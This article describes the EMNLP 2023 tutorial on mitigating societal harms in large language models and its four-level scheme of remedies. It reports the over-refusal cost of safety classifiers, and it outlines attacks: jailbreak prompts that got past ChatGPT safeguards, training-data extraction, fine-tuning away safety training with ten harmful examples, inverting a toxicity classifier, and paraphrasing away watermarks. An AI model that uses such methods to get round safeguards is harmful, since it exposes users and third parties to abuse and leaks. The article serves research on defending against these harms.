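# "Mitigating Societal Harms in Large Language Models": the EMNLP 2023 tutorial and its survey

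## What the tutorial was and which harms it covered

"Mitigating Societal Harms in Large Language Models" was a half-day tutorial on the harms that language models (LMs) can cause and technical ways to limit them. Five researchers from three American universities taught it in Singapore on 6 December 2023 at EMNLP, a major annual conference on natural language processing (NLP), the part of computer science that deals with human language. An LM assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or part of a word) given the text so far, which allows it to generate text. By 2023, companies had built LMs into chat assistants, search engines and translation tools, and researchers had found them producing slurs, stereotypes, false statements and people's phone numbers. The tutorial grouped interventions against such harms by the stage of an LM's development at which they apply.

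### The event and its origins

EMNLP tutorials introduce conference attendees to a fast-changing research topic and are taught by people who work on it. In 2023, EMNLP and two sister conferences, EACL and ACL, ran a joint call for proposals. According to ACL's *The 2023 Conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing Tutorial Abstracts* (2023), 42 proposals came in, each got at least two reviews, and six went to EMNLP. The selection criteria included clarity, novelty, likely audience and open access to the teaching materials. The harms tutorial was scheduled for 14:00 to 17:30.

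Three of the five organizers were PhD students. Sachin Kumar of Carnegie Mellon University worked on controllable generation, which means getting an LM to write text with chosen properties. Vidhisha Balachandran, also at Carnegie Mellon, worked on factual accuracy, especially in summaries. Lucille Njoo of the University of Washington worked on identifying societal harms in NLP models. The other two were assistant professors. Antonios Anastasopoulos of George Mason University studies languages with little digital text, and Yulia Tsvetkov of the University of Washington studies computational ethics.

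Kumar, Balachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Societal Harms in Large Language Models*, planned ten minutes on LMs, fifteen on harms, thirty on each of four levels of intervention and twenty on open problems, with a short break every hour. Two of the three hours would therefore go to remedies. The timetable starts at the user's end and works backward:

- **Application level:** detecting, flagging or redacting finished text.
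- **Output level:** steering the text while the LM generates it, or editing it just afterward, with the LM itself unchanged.
- **Model level:** changing the LM's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), its training objective or its architecture.
- **Data level:** removing text from the training data or adding text to it.

The part on harms came mostly from *Computational Ethics in NLP*, a course that Tsvetkov had taught since 2017. The winter 2022 edition (Tsvetkov, 2022) had separate weeks on social bias, hate speech, misinformation and privacy, and the tutorial covers the same topics in its fifteen minutes on harms. That April, Kumar, Balachandran and Tsvetkov gave a first edition of the tutorial online at The WebConf (2022), for a general computer science audience. It had 35 minutes on evaluating and detecting harms and another 35 on mitigating them with data, model and "post-processing"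 interventions.

The survey behind the Singapore edition, "Language Generation Models Can Cause Harm: So What Can We Do About It?", appeared as a preprint later in 2022 and at EACL in 2023. It dropped the split, moved detection into the application level alongside redaction, and expanded the scheme to four levels. Tsvetkov (2023) also brought the material back into teaching, with a week on mitigating harms from large LMs in the course *Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, for which Njoo was a teaching assistant.

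Little material survives from the Singapore session. Kumar and colleagues promised slides, an online repository and prerecorded lectures, but the tutorial's official record in the ACL Anthology, the field's open archive, lists neither slides nor video. The remaining sources are the eight-page abstract, the survey, and slides from a later course. Anastasopoulos taught that five-day course on the same subject at the ESSAI summer school in July 2024, with a syllabus titled *Large Language Models, Societal Harms, and their Mitigation* (Anastasopoulos, 2024). The slides for the second day, *LLM Alignment and Harms Typology* (Anastasopoulos, 2024), clearly reuse tutorial material, because they refer to "this tutorial" and explain a language model with the sample sentence "EMNLP 2023 will be held in". They also cite work from 2024, so they are good evidence of how one of the five speakers taught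 the scheme seven months later, but not a record of what the audience heard in Singapore.

### Five steps, and who controls them

Anastasopoulos describes five steps in building and using an LM. First, developers collect a large body of raw text. Second, they choose an architecture, a size and a training objective, and pretrain the LM on that text until it predicts the next token well. Third, they adapt the LM by training it further, or fine-tuning it, on smaller datasets so that it answers questions, translates or follows instructions, and sometimes they then train it on human preferences. Fourth, at inference, someone writes a prompt, and a decoding procedure turns the LM's token probabilities into text. Fifth, a developer builds the LM into a product such as a writing assistant or an AI tutor.

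Large institutions control data collection and pretraining because those steps need the most resources. A wider group of researchers and practitioners can adapt a model or choose how to run it. Application developers and system designers control the product. Decisions at any step can cause harm later, and people can also intervene at each step. The data level corresponds to data collection, the model level to pretraining and adaptation, the output level to running the model, and the application level to building the product.

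The choice of remedy therefore depends largely on access to the model. In *Harm Interventions*, the slides on remedies, Anastasopoulos (2024) lists users, application developers and testing teams as the people who can intervene at the application level. Output-level work needs access to the model's inference, and model-level work needs access to its parameters. For example, a small company might build a tutoring service on a commercial LM that it can reach only through an interface that accepts prompts and returns text. The company can screen or rewrite the replies, but it cannot retrain the LM on cleaner text and may not be able to alter the decoding. Kumar and colleagues had this situation in mind when they recommended output-level methods for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, although all of those methods except editing after generation need some control over decoding.

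### Toxicity, discrimination and exclusion

In the slides, Anastasopoulos sorts harms into three groups, while noting that there are many other ways to categorize them. The first group covers toxicity, discrimination and exclusion. Toxicity is language that is openly or subtly offensive, threatening, violent or otherwise harmful. Discrimination covers text that reinforces stereotypes about disadvantaged groups. Anastasopoulos gives the example of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, which wrote about Black people, women and gay people with more negative associations on topics related to occupation. Exclusion means worse performance for speakers of some languages or dialects, and Anastasopoulos also includes software that does poorly at recognizing Black people's names.

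Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) introduced the standard measurement of toxicity in *RealToxicityPrompts*. They took 100,000 English sentences from web pages, 25,000 from each of four bands of toxicity, and split each sentence in half, using the first half as a prompt. An LM generated 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt. Perspective API, a widely used commercial detector, scored each continuation from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.5 or more counted as toxic. The main measure is the probability that at least one of a prompt's 25 continuations is toxic.

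Anastasopoulos's slide lists GPT-3's chance of producing a toxic output in 25 generations as 87%, but that figure is correct only for prompts that are already toxic. Gehman and colleagues measured 50% for non-toxic prompts. These outnumber toxic prompts in the dataset by more than three to one, so the overall average is about 58%. Even that overstates the rate in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately oversampled toxic sentences.

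The measure also picks up rare events. If every prompt were alike and every try independent, a 3% chance of toxicity per continuation would give about a 50% chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries. A 3% failure rate is still serious for a product with millions of users, but it would be misleading to describe it as "half of innocent prompts lead to toxic text".

The toxicity scores also call for caution because Perspective, an automated detector, assigned them. When three of the researchers rated 100 GPT-2 outputs by hand, they agreed with Perspective 80% of the time, compared with 88% for human-written documents. Such detectors are also known to overrate toxicity in African American English. Another caution is that all five LMs tested were pretrained models without the safety training that chat assistants now get. Anastasopoulos adds that ChatGPT has more safeguards, but that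 users have got around them with specially written prompts.

The same experiment provides an early comparison of remedies. Gehman and colleagues started from GPT-2, which had a 48% chance of producing at least one toxic continuation on non-toxic prompts. Blocking a list of bad words lowered this only to 43%, while further pretraining on non-toxic documents lowered it to 23%. A decoding method called PPLM, which uses a toxicity classifier to push the LM's internal state away from toxic text, lowered it to 17% but took 14 seconds per continuation instead of 0.2. Part of PPLM's lead comes from the researchers drawing only ten continuations per prompt for it to save computing time, which gave it fewer chances to produce a toxic one than the other methods had.

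### Factual error and deliberate falsehood

LMs often write fluent but false text. The organizers call it misinformation when the error is accidental and disinformation when someone produces the falsehood to manipulate people. An LM may write the same sentence in both cases, so the text alone does not always show which it is.

For disinformation, Anastasopoulos cites an experiment with Grover, an LM that Rowan Zellers and colleagues built to write and detect fake news. People rated Grover's propaganda as more plausible than the original human-written propaganda. For accidental factual errors, the slides rely on examples, such as a GPT-3 summary that reads well but contains incorrect information. According to the slides, more powerful LMs produce more complex errors, including invented concepts, unverifiable statements and events in the wrong order. If so, a detector built on the mistakes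 of older models may miss those of newer ones.

### Privacy violations

An LM can also reveal personal information, and the way developers train it makes this likely. Training adjusts the weights θ to minimize

L(θ) = −log ∏ f_θ(x_i | x_1, …, x_{i−1}),

where f_θ is the probability that the LM gives to each token x_i of the training text after the tokens before it. An LM that could recite its whole training set would get a perfect score. Many researchers nevertheless assumed that large LMs memorized little, because they predicted unseen text almost as well as their training text.

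Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, showed that there are exceptions to this average. They had GPT-2 generate a large amount of text and ranked the samples by signs that they came from its training data, such as GPT-2 assigning a passage a much higher probability than a reference model does. They took 100 candidates from each combination of three sampling methods and six ranking methods, 1,800 in all, and GPT-2's creators helped check them against the training data. More than 600 were verbatim copies, and in the best combination 67% were. One contained a person's full name, postal address, email address, phone number and fax number.

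Those percentages apply only to candidates the ranking had selected, so they are weak evidence of how often GPT-2 leaks in ordinary use. The rarity of the leaked text in the training data is more troubling. Carlini and colleagues call a string "k-eidetic memorized" if it can be extracted from the LM and occurs in at most k training documents. They recovered strings with k = 1, meaning that each came from a single web page, though it could appear several times on that page. Larger models also leaked more than smaller ones.

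The researchers argue that GPT-2 could violate privacy even though its training data was public, because privacy depends on context. The person in their example had posted contact details for a software project, and the LM reproduced them in an unrelated context.

About a week before the tutorial, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) extended the finding to ChatGPT, which output memorized training text under an attack based on repeating a token. Anastasopoulos also cites work in which ChatGPT copied personal details from the user's input into its output, and telling it to comply with privacy rules reduced the copying but did not stop it.

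### What the organizers left out, and where remedies are missing

Anastasopoulos's slides limit the subject to technical solutions to "tangible harms" in today's society, excluding existential risk from AI and policy solutions. They also exclude models that do not generate text. The slides mention economic and environmental effects, such as a widening gap between rich and poor or the carbon footprint of training, but do not cover them because they need regulation as well as engineering. The stated aim is to present algorithmic solutions that individuals can use in practice. That aim is reasonable for a three-hour tutorial, but it fits the data level poorly because, according to the same slides, large institutions control the collection of pretraining text.

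Kumar and colleagues also say they will focus on representational harms, meaning harms caused by how a group is portrayed. Yet the timetable includes leaked phone numbers, which do not fit that description, and factual errors, most of which do not fit it either. The coverage of remedies is similarly uneven. The table below lists, for each harm, the kinds of work the abstract mentions at each level. An empty cell means the abstract mentions no such work, not that none exists.

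| Harm | Application | Output | Model | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Detecting toxic text; warnings and redaction | Decoding that demotes harmful content | Fine-tuning on non-toxic text | Removing toxic documents; adding safer examples |
| Discrimination | Detecting bias | Rewriting biased text | – | Adding examples that offset gender bias |
| Exclusion | – | – | Fine-tuning for languages with little text | – |
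| Factual error | Fact-checking; detecting invented content | Constrained decoding; correcting summaries | Training objectives that favor consistency with a source | – |
| Privacy violation | – | – | – | – |

Exclusion has one entry, a paper on adapting a pretrained language model to translate languages with few available texts. Factual error has no entries at the data level, although Anastasopoulos lists conspiracy theories and misinformation in web data among the causes of harm.

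The empty row for privacy is the hardest to explain, since the tutorial's own example came with suggested remedies. Carlini and colleagues discuss differentially private training, which mathematically guarantees a limit on how much an LM can reveal about any one record, but takes longer and usually produces a less useful model. They also recommend removing duplicate documents, which reduces memorization but cannot stop every attack. By 2024 the remedies included at least one for privacy, as Anastasopoulos mentions fine-tuning an LM on text from which developers have filtered personal information.

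## Detecting harmful text and steering what a model writes

A developer who cannot retrain an LM can still intervene at the application and output levels. Most methods at these levels work without access to the LM's weights, but nearly all need a detector, a classifier or other test that scores text for a harm such as toxicity or factual error. The detector's quality therefore limits what these methods can do.

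### Detecting toxic text

The simplest detector is a list of offensive words. It is fast and easy to inspect, but it flags a news report that quotes a slur and misses an insult made of ordinary words. Changing one character or running words together also defeats it. Classifiers that learn from labeled examples do better. Early ones used features such as word sequences, capitalization and sentiment, while later ones are fine-tuned LMs that can use a word's context. The slides by Anastasopoulos also cover a newer approach, in which a developer gives a large LM a few labeled examples and asks it to judge the text. The developer can then change the policy by editing the prompt, but every check requires running a large model.

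Good training data for classifiers is hard to get. News sites and online communities delete abusive posts, and privacy rules restrict access to others. User reports are unreliable labels because trolls flag harmless posts. Reading abusive posts can also harm annotators. Even with enough data, microaggressions and sarcasm are hard to detect because they contain no openly toxic words. Toxic text from a language model may also differ from the human posts the classifier was trained on.

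Perspective API, for years the standard detector in toxicity research, will close after 31 December 2026. In its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw, the Google unit behind the service, cites advances in AI and lower demand for a standalone tool, and says it will not help users migrate. Researchers who repeat an older experiment after that date will need a different detector. Unless they also use it to rescore the old outputs, they will not know whether a changed toxicity score comes from the LM or from the new detector.

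### Detecting factual errors

Factual errors are easiest to study in summaries, because a checker can compare each claim with the source article. *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov, 2021) divides such errors into seven types. The examples below assume an article about the first Ebola vaccine, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved in 2019.

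| Where the error lies | Type | Example of a faulty summary |
|---|---|---|
| Within a statement | Wrong relation | The FDA rejected the Ebola vaccine |
| Within a statement | Wrong entity | The FDA approved a COVID-19 vaccine in 2019 |
| Within a statement | Wrong circumstance | The FDA approved the Ebola vaccine in 2014 |
| Between statements | Wrong reference | "They" appears, but the summary has not mentioned any people |
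| Between statements | Wrong link | Human trials came before scientists sequenced the virus's DNA |
| Impossible to verify | Outside the article | China has started trials of a COVID-19 vaccine |
| Impossible to verify | Ungrammatical | The sentence is too garbled to mean anything |

The researchers collected 2,250 summaries by nine models, and three people judged every sentence. About 60% of the summaries contained at least one error. The rate was 43% on CNN/DM, a set of news articles with summaries of about three sentences, and 92% on XSum, where each summary is a single, more freely worded sentence.

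They then compared the human judgments with the scores of automatic detectors. They controlled for the model and dataset behind each summary, because a detector can appear accurate merely by giving lower scores to a weak model's summaries. The best correlation was 0.27, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. FactCC, a classifier built for this purpose, reached 0.20. Simple word overlap with a reference summary reached 0.14, and one detector that works by generating and answering questions scored 0.00.

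Training explains part of these detectors' weakness. Human labels are expensive, so developers trained FactCC on correct sentences in which a program had swapped names, numbers, dates or pronouns. These errors resemble the mistakes of older summarizers. Pretrained models make fewer mistakes within a statement, so a larger share of their errors is in how statements relate to each other. FactCC's scores were almost unrelated to errors of that kind. Its correlation was 0.36 on CNN/DM but only 0.07 on XSum, where the most common error is adding information from outside the article.

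Text without a source article is harder to check. Anastasopoulos covers systems that retrieve evidence and compare the claim with it. He also covers SelfCheckGPT, which samples several answers to the same question from an LM. If the answers disagree, the details are probably made up. This method needs no outside evidence, but it cannot detect an error that appears in every answer.

### Identifying machine-written text

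For disinformation, the tutorial's scheme includes detectors that estimate whether a machine wrote a text. GLTR highlights each word according to how highly an LM ranks it as the next word, since human writing contains more low-ranked words. DetectGPT makes many small rewrites of a passage and compares the probability an LM assigns to each with the probability of the original. Almost any rewrite tends to lower the probability of machine-written text, because LMs generate likely wording to begin with, but a rewrite of human text may raise or lower it.

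These methods generalize poorly. Anastasopoulos warns that results vary with the LM's architecture, size and training data, and with the decoding method. More fundamentally, the methods detect whether an LM wrote a text, not whether the text is deceptive. They may flag an honest student who used an LM to polish an essay and miss lies that a propagandist wrote by hand.

Watermarking makes detection easier by adding a statistical signal during generation. In the best-known scheme, by John Kirchenbauer and colleagues, a secret key and the preceding token determine a random split of the vocabulary. The software slightly raises the probability of one part, the "green" tokens. Anyone with the key can later repeat the splits and count the green tokens. If g of a text's T tokens are green, and green tokens make up a fraction γ of the vocabulary, the test statistic is

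z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)).

With γ = 0.5, a text of 200 tokens should contain about 100 green tokens by chance. A text with 130 has a z of about 4.2, and a score that high would occur by chance in roughly one in 90,000 texts.

The watermark signal is weak in short texts and in predictable ones such as computer code, where the LM has little choice of words. Paraphrasing can remove it. Watermarking also depends on the cooperation of whoever runs the LM, since users of a downloadable model can switch the watermark off. Anastasopoulos lists watermarking among the detectors, but adding the watermark requires control over decoding.

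Watermarking has nevertheless reached large products. In 2024 Google DeepMind reported testing its SynthID-Text watermark on nearly 20 million Gemini chatbot responses, with no noticeable loss in user ratings. The EU's AI Act, adopted that year, requires providers of text generators to mark their output in a machine-readable way as far as technically feasible, but it does not prescribe a technique. This requirement was originally set to apply from August 2026. California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and audio but not text.

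### Flagging, redaction and safety classifiers

Once a detector has scored a text, an application can show the text with a warning or withhold it. A warning is useful even with an imperfect detector, because it reminds users not to trust the text completely. Redacting part of a text is riskier, because removing a phrase can change the meaning of the rest.

Neither remedy works well in some products. A voice assistant cannot put a label beside a sentence, and a spoken warning before each doubtful answer would soon become tiresome. In autocomplete, users may accept a suggestion despite the warning. The survey behind the tutorial also rules out redaction for autocomplete, which seems too strong because the software can withhold the suggestion.

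Chat services now commonly run classifiers on both the user's prompt and the LM's reply. In January 2025, Anthropic published unusually detailed figures for its Constitutional Classifiers, which target attempts to get dangerous information such as help with chemical weapons. In an automated test, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 86% to 4.4%. The classifiers increased refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or 3,800 per million requests, and raised computing costs by 23.7%.

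A redesign in January 2026 reduced the refusal rate to 0.05% and the extra computation to about 1%. The redesigned system first runs a lightweight check on the LM's internal activations, then sends only suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier. Application developers who reach an LM through an interface cannot build that first check themselves. The results come from a narrow category of dangerous requests, so they do not show that a toxicity classifier could reach similarly low error rates.

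### Correcting or choosing finished text

In post-editing, a second model rewrites the first model's output to try to repair it. This avoids discarding an otherwise useful summary because of one wrong date.

*Correcting Diverse Factual Errors in Abstractive Summarization via Post-Editing and Language Model* (Balachandran, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2022) introduced FactEdit, an editor trained on errors meant to be more realistic than swapped names and dates. The researchers removed a phrase from a correct summary and had a language model propose replacements. The model's lower-ranked proposals were usually plausible but false, so they inserted those and trained FactEdit to restore the original. They left 20% of the examples unchanged to teach it not to edit correct text.

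Balachandran and colleagues report that FactEdit raised the share of summaries that an automatic detector rated factual by about 11 points on CNN/DM and 31 on XSum, averaged over the models in FRANK. The CNN/DM average matches their detailed results only if it excludes a model that mostly copies sentences, whose score fell after editing. With that model included, the gain is about 8 points. On the full test sets, with summaries from the stronger BART model, the gains were under 2 points on both detectors used. One was FactCC, which had correlated weakly with human judgment in FRANK, and the other was related to another detector that had too. Human evidence is limited. Two annotators rated 20 edited summaries at 3.3 out of 5 for factuality, against 3.1 for an earlier editor. Balachandran and colleagues also warn that FactEdit often rewrites correct summaries and can introduce new errors, so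 its output needs checking too.

In best-of-N sampling, an LM writes N candidates and a detector picks the best. This requires no training beyond the detector, but it multiplies the computation needed for generation by N. It can also fail when good candidates are rare. If an LM produces an acceptable reply 10% of the time, ten independent attempts will include at least one in only 65% of cases. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) found that choosing among ten outputs worked poorly for toxic prompts because GPT-2 rarely continued them in a non-toxic way.

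### Steering each token

Decoding methods intervene earlier, while the LM is still choosing tokens. The crudest is a blocklist, which sets the probability of forbidden tokens to zero and rescales the others so that they again add up to one. A more flexible method multiplies each token's probability by a classifier's estimate that the finished text will have a desired property, such as being non-toxic. Suppose an LM is choosing among four tokens:

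| Token | LM's probability | After blocking A | Classifier score | Probability × score | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.27 | 0.66 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Both methods nearly or entirely eliminate token A. Blocking also doubles the probability of D, which is not on the list but would probably lead to toxic text. The classifier lowers D's probability instead.

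The multiplication follows from Bayes' rule. If a is the desired property and x a possible next token, then

P(x | prefix, a) = P(a | prefix, x) · P(x | prefix) / P(a | prefix).

The denominator is the same for every candidate token, so one can drop it and rescale at the end:

P(x | prefix, a) ∝ P(a | prefix, x) · P(x | prefix).

The LM already supplies the last factor, and *FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) trains a small classifier to supply the other. An ordinary classifier judges complete texts, but during decoding only the beginning exists, so FUDGE cuts each training text at every possible point and gives each beginning the label of the complete text. The classifier learns to predict that label from the beginning alone. FUDGE needs only the LM's output probabilities, not its weights. A developer can combine several properties by multiplying in a classifier for each, provided the properties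 are roughly independent.

Yang and Klein tested FUDGE on poetry, where a fixed program can check the result. Given the first line of a couplet, GPT-2 had to write a second line that rhymed, followed the meter and ended a sentence. FUDGE succeeded 44% of the time, compared with 21% for a fine-tuned GPT-2 and 0% for PPLM, which steers the LM through its internal state. Shakespeare's second lines passed only 45% of the time, so the checker was narrow. Even so, the result shows that guided decoding makes a desired property more likely but doesn't guarantee it. The classifier's predictions are approximate, and to save time FUDGE evaluates only the 200 most likely tokens at each step.

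A malicious user with access to the output probabilities could use the same rule and a toxicity classifier to make an LM more abusive. Replacing each score in the example with its complement, so that 0.02 becomes 0.98, raises token A's probability from 0.50 to 0.83.

### Steering a whole passage

Judging a text from its beginning is difficult, and several constraints may conflict later in a sentence. Kumar, Paria and Tsvetkov (2022), in *Gradient-Based Constrained Sampling from Language Models*, avoided this by revising the entire passage at once. Their method, MuCoLa, starts with random tokens and adjusts them for up to 250 rounds to lower

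E(y) = −log P(y | prompt) + Σ λᵢ (fᵢ(y) − εᵢ).

The first term is low when the LM assigns the passage y a high probability. Each fᵢ measures an unwanted property, such as the probability of toxicity, and εᵢ is the highest value allowed. The weight λᵢ grows while fᵢ exceeds that limit and shrinks toward zero once fᵢ is within it, so that eventually only the first term affects the result. Random noise in each round produces varied outputs.

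The researchers ran the *RealToxicityPrompts* test on 10,000 non-toxic prompts. GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation for 52% of them. This fell to 37% with FUDGE, 12% with DExperts and 9% with MuCoLa. DExperts compares an LM trained on non-toxic text with one trained on toxic text. It did slightly better than MuCoLa on the average toxicity score of each prompt's most toxic continuation. Human raters found the two methods equal on toxicity, though MuCoLa stayed closer to the topic.

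MuCoLa is 15 to 20 times slower than ordinary decoding. It requires the output length to be set in advance and tends to produce repetitive text in longer passages. It also computes gradients through the language model, so it needs access to the weights even though it leaves them unchanged.

### When the detector is wrong

If a detector wrongly classifies a dialect as toxic, a decoding method that relies on that detector will avoid the dialect. In the four-token example, suppose token B is a harmless word typical of African American English (AAE). If a biased classifier scores it 0.1 instead of 0.9, its final probability falls from 0.66 to 0.18.

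Such bias is common in detectors. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) report that Perspective scored "I saw him yesterday" as 6% toxic and its African American English (AAE) equivalent, "I saw his ass yesterday", as 95% toxic. They also estimated the dialect of each tweet in two widely used labeled collections, of about 25,000 and 100,000 tweets, from its vocabulary, and trained a classifier on each collection. The classifier from the smaller collection labeled 46.3% of non-offensive AAE tweets as offensive, compared with 9.0% of non-offensive tweets in White-aligned English. For the larger collection and the label "abusive", the corresponding figures were 26.0% and 4.5%.

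An experiment pointed to the annotators as one cause. Sap and colleagues collected five ratings for each of 1,351 tweets under three conditions. Without extra information, annotators said that an AAE tweet could offend someone in 42.5% of cases. This fell to 33.1% when the instructions named the dialect, and to 30.1% when they asked annotators to consider the author's likely race. Some of the drop may reflect a wish not to appear prejudiced, and three-quarters of the annotators were White. Still, the experiment shows that labels developers treat as facts about a text depend partly on what annotators know about the speaker.

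Xu and colleagues then tested how using such labels to control generation affects GPT-2. They applied four detoxification methods: fine-tuning on non-toxic comments, PPLM, best-of-ten selection, and GeDi, which steers decoding with a second, smaller LM. They compared perplexity, a measure of how poorly an LM predicts a text, on non-toxic AAE tweets and their equivalents in White-aligned English. Before detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on the AAE tweets. The ratio rose to almost 400 as the researchers increased GeDi's strength.

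That figure comes from an extreme setting, and some of the general loss in quality occurred because the methods were trained on news-site comments but tested on tweets. But human ratings showed the same pattern. Crowdworkers compared continuations of 50 prompts in each dialect with those of ordinary GPT-2, and all the detoxified versions were more likely to drift off topic after AAE prompts. Fine-tuning uses no detector during decoding, but it relied on the same biased labels and had the same problem. A chatbot detoxified this way could force AAE speakers to change how they write to get a useful answer.

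The survey proposes replacing detectors that give a single yes-or-no verdict with finer-grained ones that can explain their decisions. A toxicity detector could mark the offending words, which was the task in a 2021 shared competition. A reviewer could then notice when the detector had flagged a post because of a harmless dialect word. A detector of factual errors could report which of FRANK's seven types it had found, and an editor could then apply a suitable correction.

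There is some evidence that finer categories help people judge text. With FRANK's categories, the majority view of three crowdworkers reached a chance-corrected agreement of 0.86 with an expert's, whereas earlier work had reached at most 0.74 even with more than nine workers. Agreement on the exact type of error was only 0.39, so a detector trained on those finer labels would also learn from the annotators' disagreements. Explanations alone cannot fix biased training data. If a classifier highlights a harmless AAE word as toxic, its error is easier to find, but someone still has to correct the label and retrain the classifier.

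## Changing the model itself

Detectors and decoding methods must be applied to every reply because they leave the LM as likely as before to produce harmful text. Model-level interventions change the LM itself, so they usually require working at the company that trained it or using an LM that anyone can download. Anastasopoulos presents them in order of the resources they require: editing a trained model, fine-tuning it, and building a different kind of LM that looks facts up.

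The survey behind the tutorial has one paragraph on learning from human preferences and no category for refusals. It describes editing as a less explored but computationally practical alternative to fine-tuning. By July 2024, the tutorial slides had separate parts on preference tuning and refusals, and described refusals as the most generally applicable approach in LMs at the time. By then, ChatGPT, which OpenAI released weeks after the survey's first version, had made preference-tuned assistants the usual way people used LMs.

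### Editing single facts

Model editing adds or deletes one input-output pair in a trained LM. Suppose a country has a new prime minister and the LM still gives the old name. Anastasopoulos lists three aims. Reliability means the LM now gives the new name. Generalization means it also does so when someone asks who leads the government. Locality means its answers about other countries stay the same. For toxicity, an edit would lower the probability of an offensive statement and all its paraphrases.

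The slides take their two families of methods from *Editing Large Language Models* (2023). One family keeps the original weights and stores the edits separately, either in a datastore that the system consults when a question falls within an edit's scope or in a small set of added parameters. The other family changes the weights. Some of its methods train a second network to predict the necessary update. Others first locate the layer where a change most affects the answer, then solve for a small correction Δ to that layer's weights W:

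minimize Σᵢ ‖(W + Δ)kᵢ − mᵢ‖ + λ Σⱼ ‖(W + Δ)kⱼ − mⱼ‖.

Here kᵢ is the LM's internal representation of the subject, such as the country, as it enters the layer, and mᵢ is the output that would lead to the new answer. The second sum covers unrelated subjects, whose outputs should stay the same, and λ sets how heavily changes to those outputs count. An edit for one subject can also change the outputs for others. For example, if W and k are single numbers, with W = 2 and k = 3, the output is 6, and getting 9 instead requires Δ = 1. But an unrelated input of 1 then gives 3 instead of 2. Real layers have thousands of dimensions, which leaves room to keep edits apart, but that room is limited.

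Pinter and Elhadad (2023), in *Emptying the Ocean with a Spoon*, object to model editing as a whole. They first argue that there are too many facts to keep up with, since over 100 million are notable and they change daily. That figure counts entries in the database Wikidata, each of which can hold many facts, so it is probably far too low. Editing only the important facts introduces bias, because a developer has to choose which ones are important. Their second argument is that facts depend on each other. Adding "Jack Depp is the son of Johnny Depp" implies that Johnny's daughter, Lily-Rose, is Jack's sister. Updating all such consequences consistently is computationally hard even in systems built from explicit logical rules. Some questions also don't need a new fact. If a user asks which government agency faked the moon landing, the LM should challenge the premise.

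*Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024) replies that research on editing is necessary anyway, because LMs should be able to take in new facts and people should be able to control individual facts. That is a good reason to want editing to work, but it has mostly done poorly in tests. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* checked whether related facts changed after 5,000 edits and found that prominent methods did not change them consistently. A simple baseline that put the new fact in the prompt scored best.

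*The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested six methods more strictly than earlier work had, using questions that a Llama 2 chat model had answered wrongly. The edited models got 38.5% of them right on average, whereas earlier work had reported about 96%. Those earlier tests supplied the correct answer token by token while the LM was generating, so a mistake could not affect later tokens, and they cut the output off at the length of the correct answer. Success in the stricter test ranged from 61% for a constrained form of fine-tuning to 1% for GRACE, which stores edits outside the original weights and often led the LM to follow a correct answer with false statements. After 1,000 edits in a row, average success was about 10%. *BetaEdit* (2026) introduces a method for such long sequences, and in its tests several older methods scored zero after thousands of edits.

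Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) found a more basic fault in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*. They edited LMs to complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English", and the edited LMs also wrote "English" when the prompt ended in "is not". All nine editing methods failed this kind of test on all four datasets. Editing with the negated sentence didn't help, because the LMs then wrote "English" after the positive prompt as well. The edit seems to link a name to a word without changing what the LM can infer about the person.

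Reducing bias may take fewer edits than correcting facts, since there are fewer stereotypes than facts. *DUnE* (2023), a benchmark the slides cite, includes plain-language edits meant to reduce bias. But the scope of such an edit is even harder to define than that of an edit to a fact about one person, so generalization and locality are harder to check.

### Fine-tuning toward good behavior

Fine-tuning changes behavior more broadly. A developer trains the LM on examples of the desired output, such as factual text, non-toxic text, text without personal details, or polite refusals. Training only a small number of added weights, called adapters, makes this affordable for small teams, but writing good examples is still expensive.

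The order of training matters because most LMs also need tuning for a task. Safety tuning can make the LM worse at the task by shifting its outputs if it comes last, but if it comes first, the task data can bring harmful behavior back. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed this in 2023 when they removed much of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training by tuning it on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. Tuning on ordinary, harmless datasets also weakened the safety training, though to a lesser degree. The slides cite this work beside the first problem, but it is evidence of the second.

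Mixing task and safety examples in one training run avoids training on either kind last, which is probably why it became the dominant approach. However, it requires the original pretrained model and the instruction data, and companies often release neither. Outside developers usually have to tune a finished assistant instead, so Qi's result applies most to them.

### Subtracting bad behavior

Instead of collecting good examples, a developer can train a copy of the LM on bad ones and then move the original weights the opposite way. Anastasopoulos teaches the version by Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues from 2022. If θ stands for the original weights and θ_bad for those of the copy, the difference θ_bad − θ is called a task vector, and

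θ_new = θ − λ(θ_bad − θ).

If a weight of 0.40 rises to 0.55 after training on toxic text, the difference is 0.15. Subtracting λ times this difference from the original weight gives 0.25 when λ = 1 and 0.325 when λ = 0.5. The same subtraction applies to every weight in the LM.

Ilharco and colleagues tried this on GPT-2 Large with toxic online comments. The share of outputs that a detector labeled toxic fell from 4.8% to 0.8%. Perplexity on Wikipedia text, where lower is better, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments did worse on both measures, with 1.8% toxic outputs and a perplexity of 17.2. Anastasopoulos adds that a developer can subtract several behaviors one after another, whereas repeated fine-tuning for good behavior may weaken the LM's other abilities.

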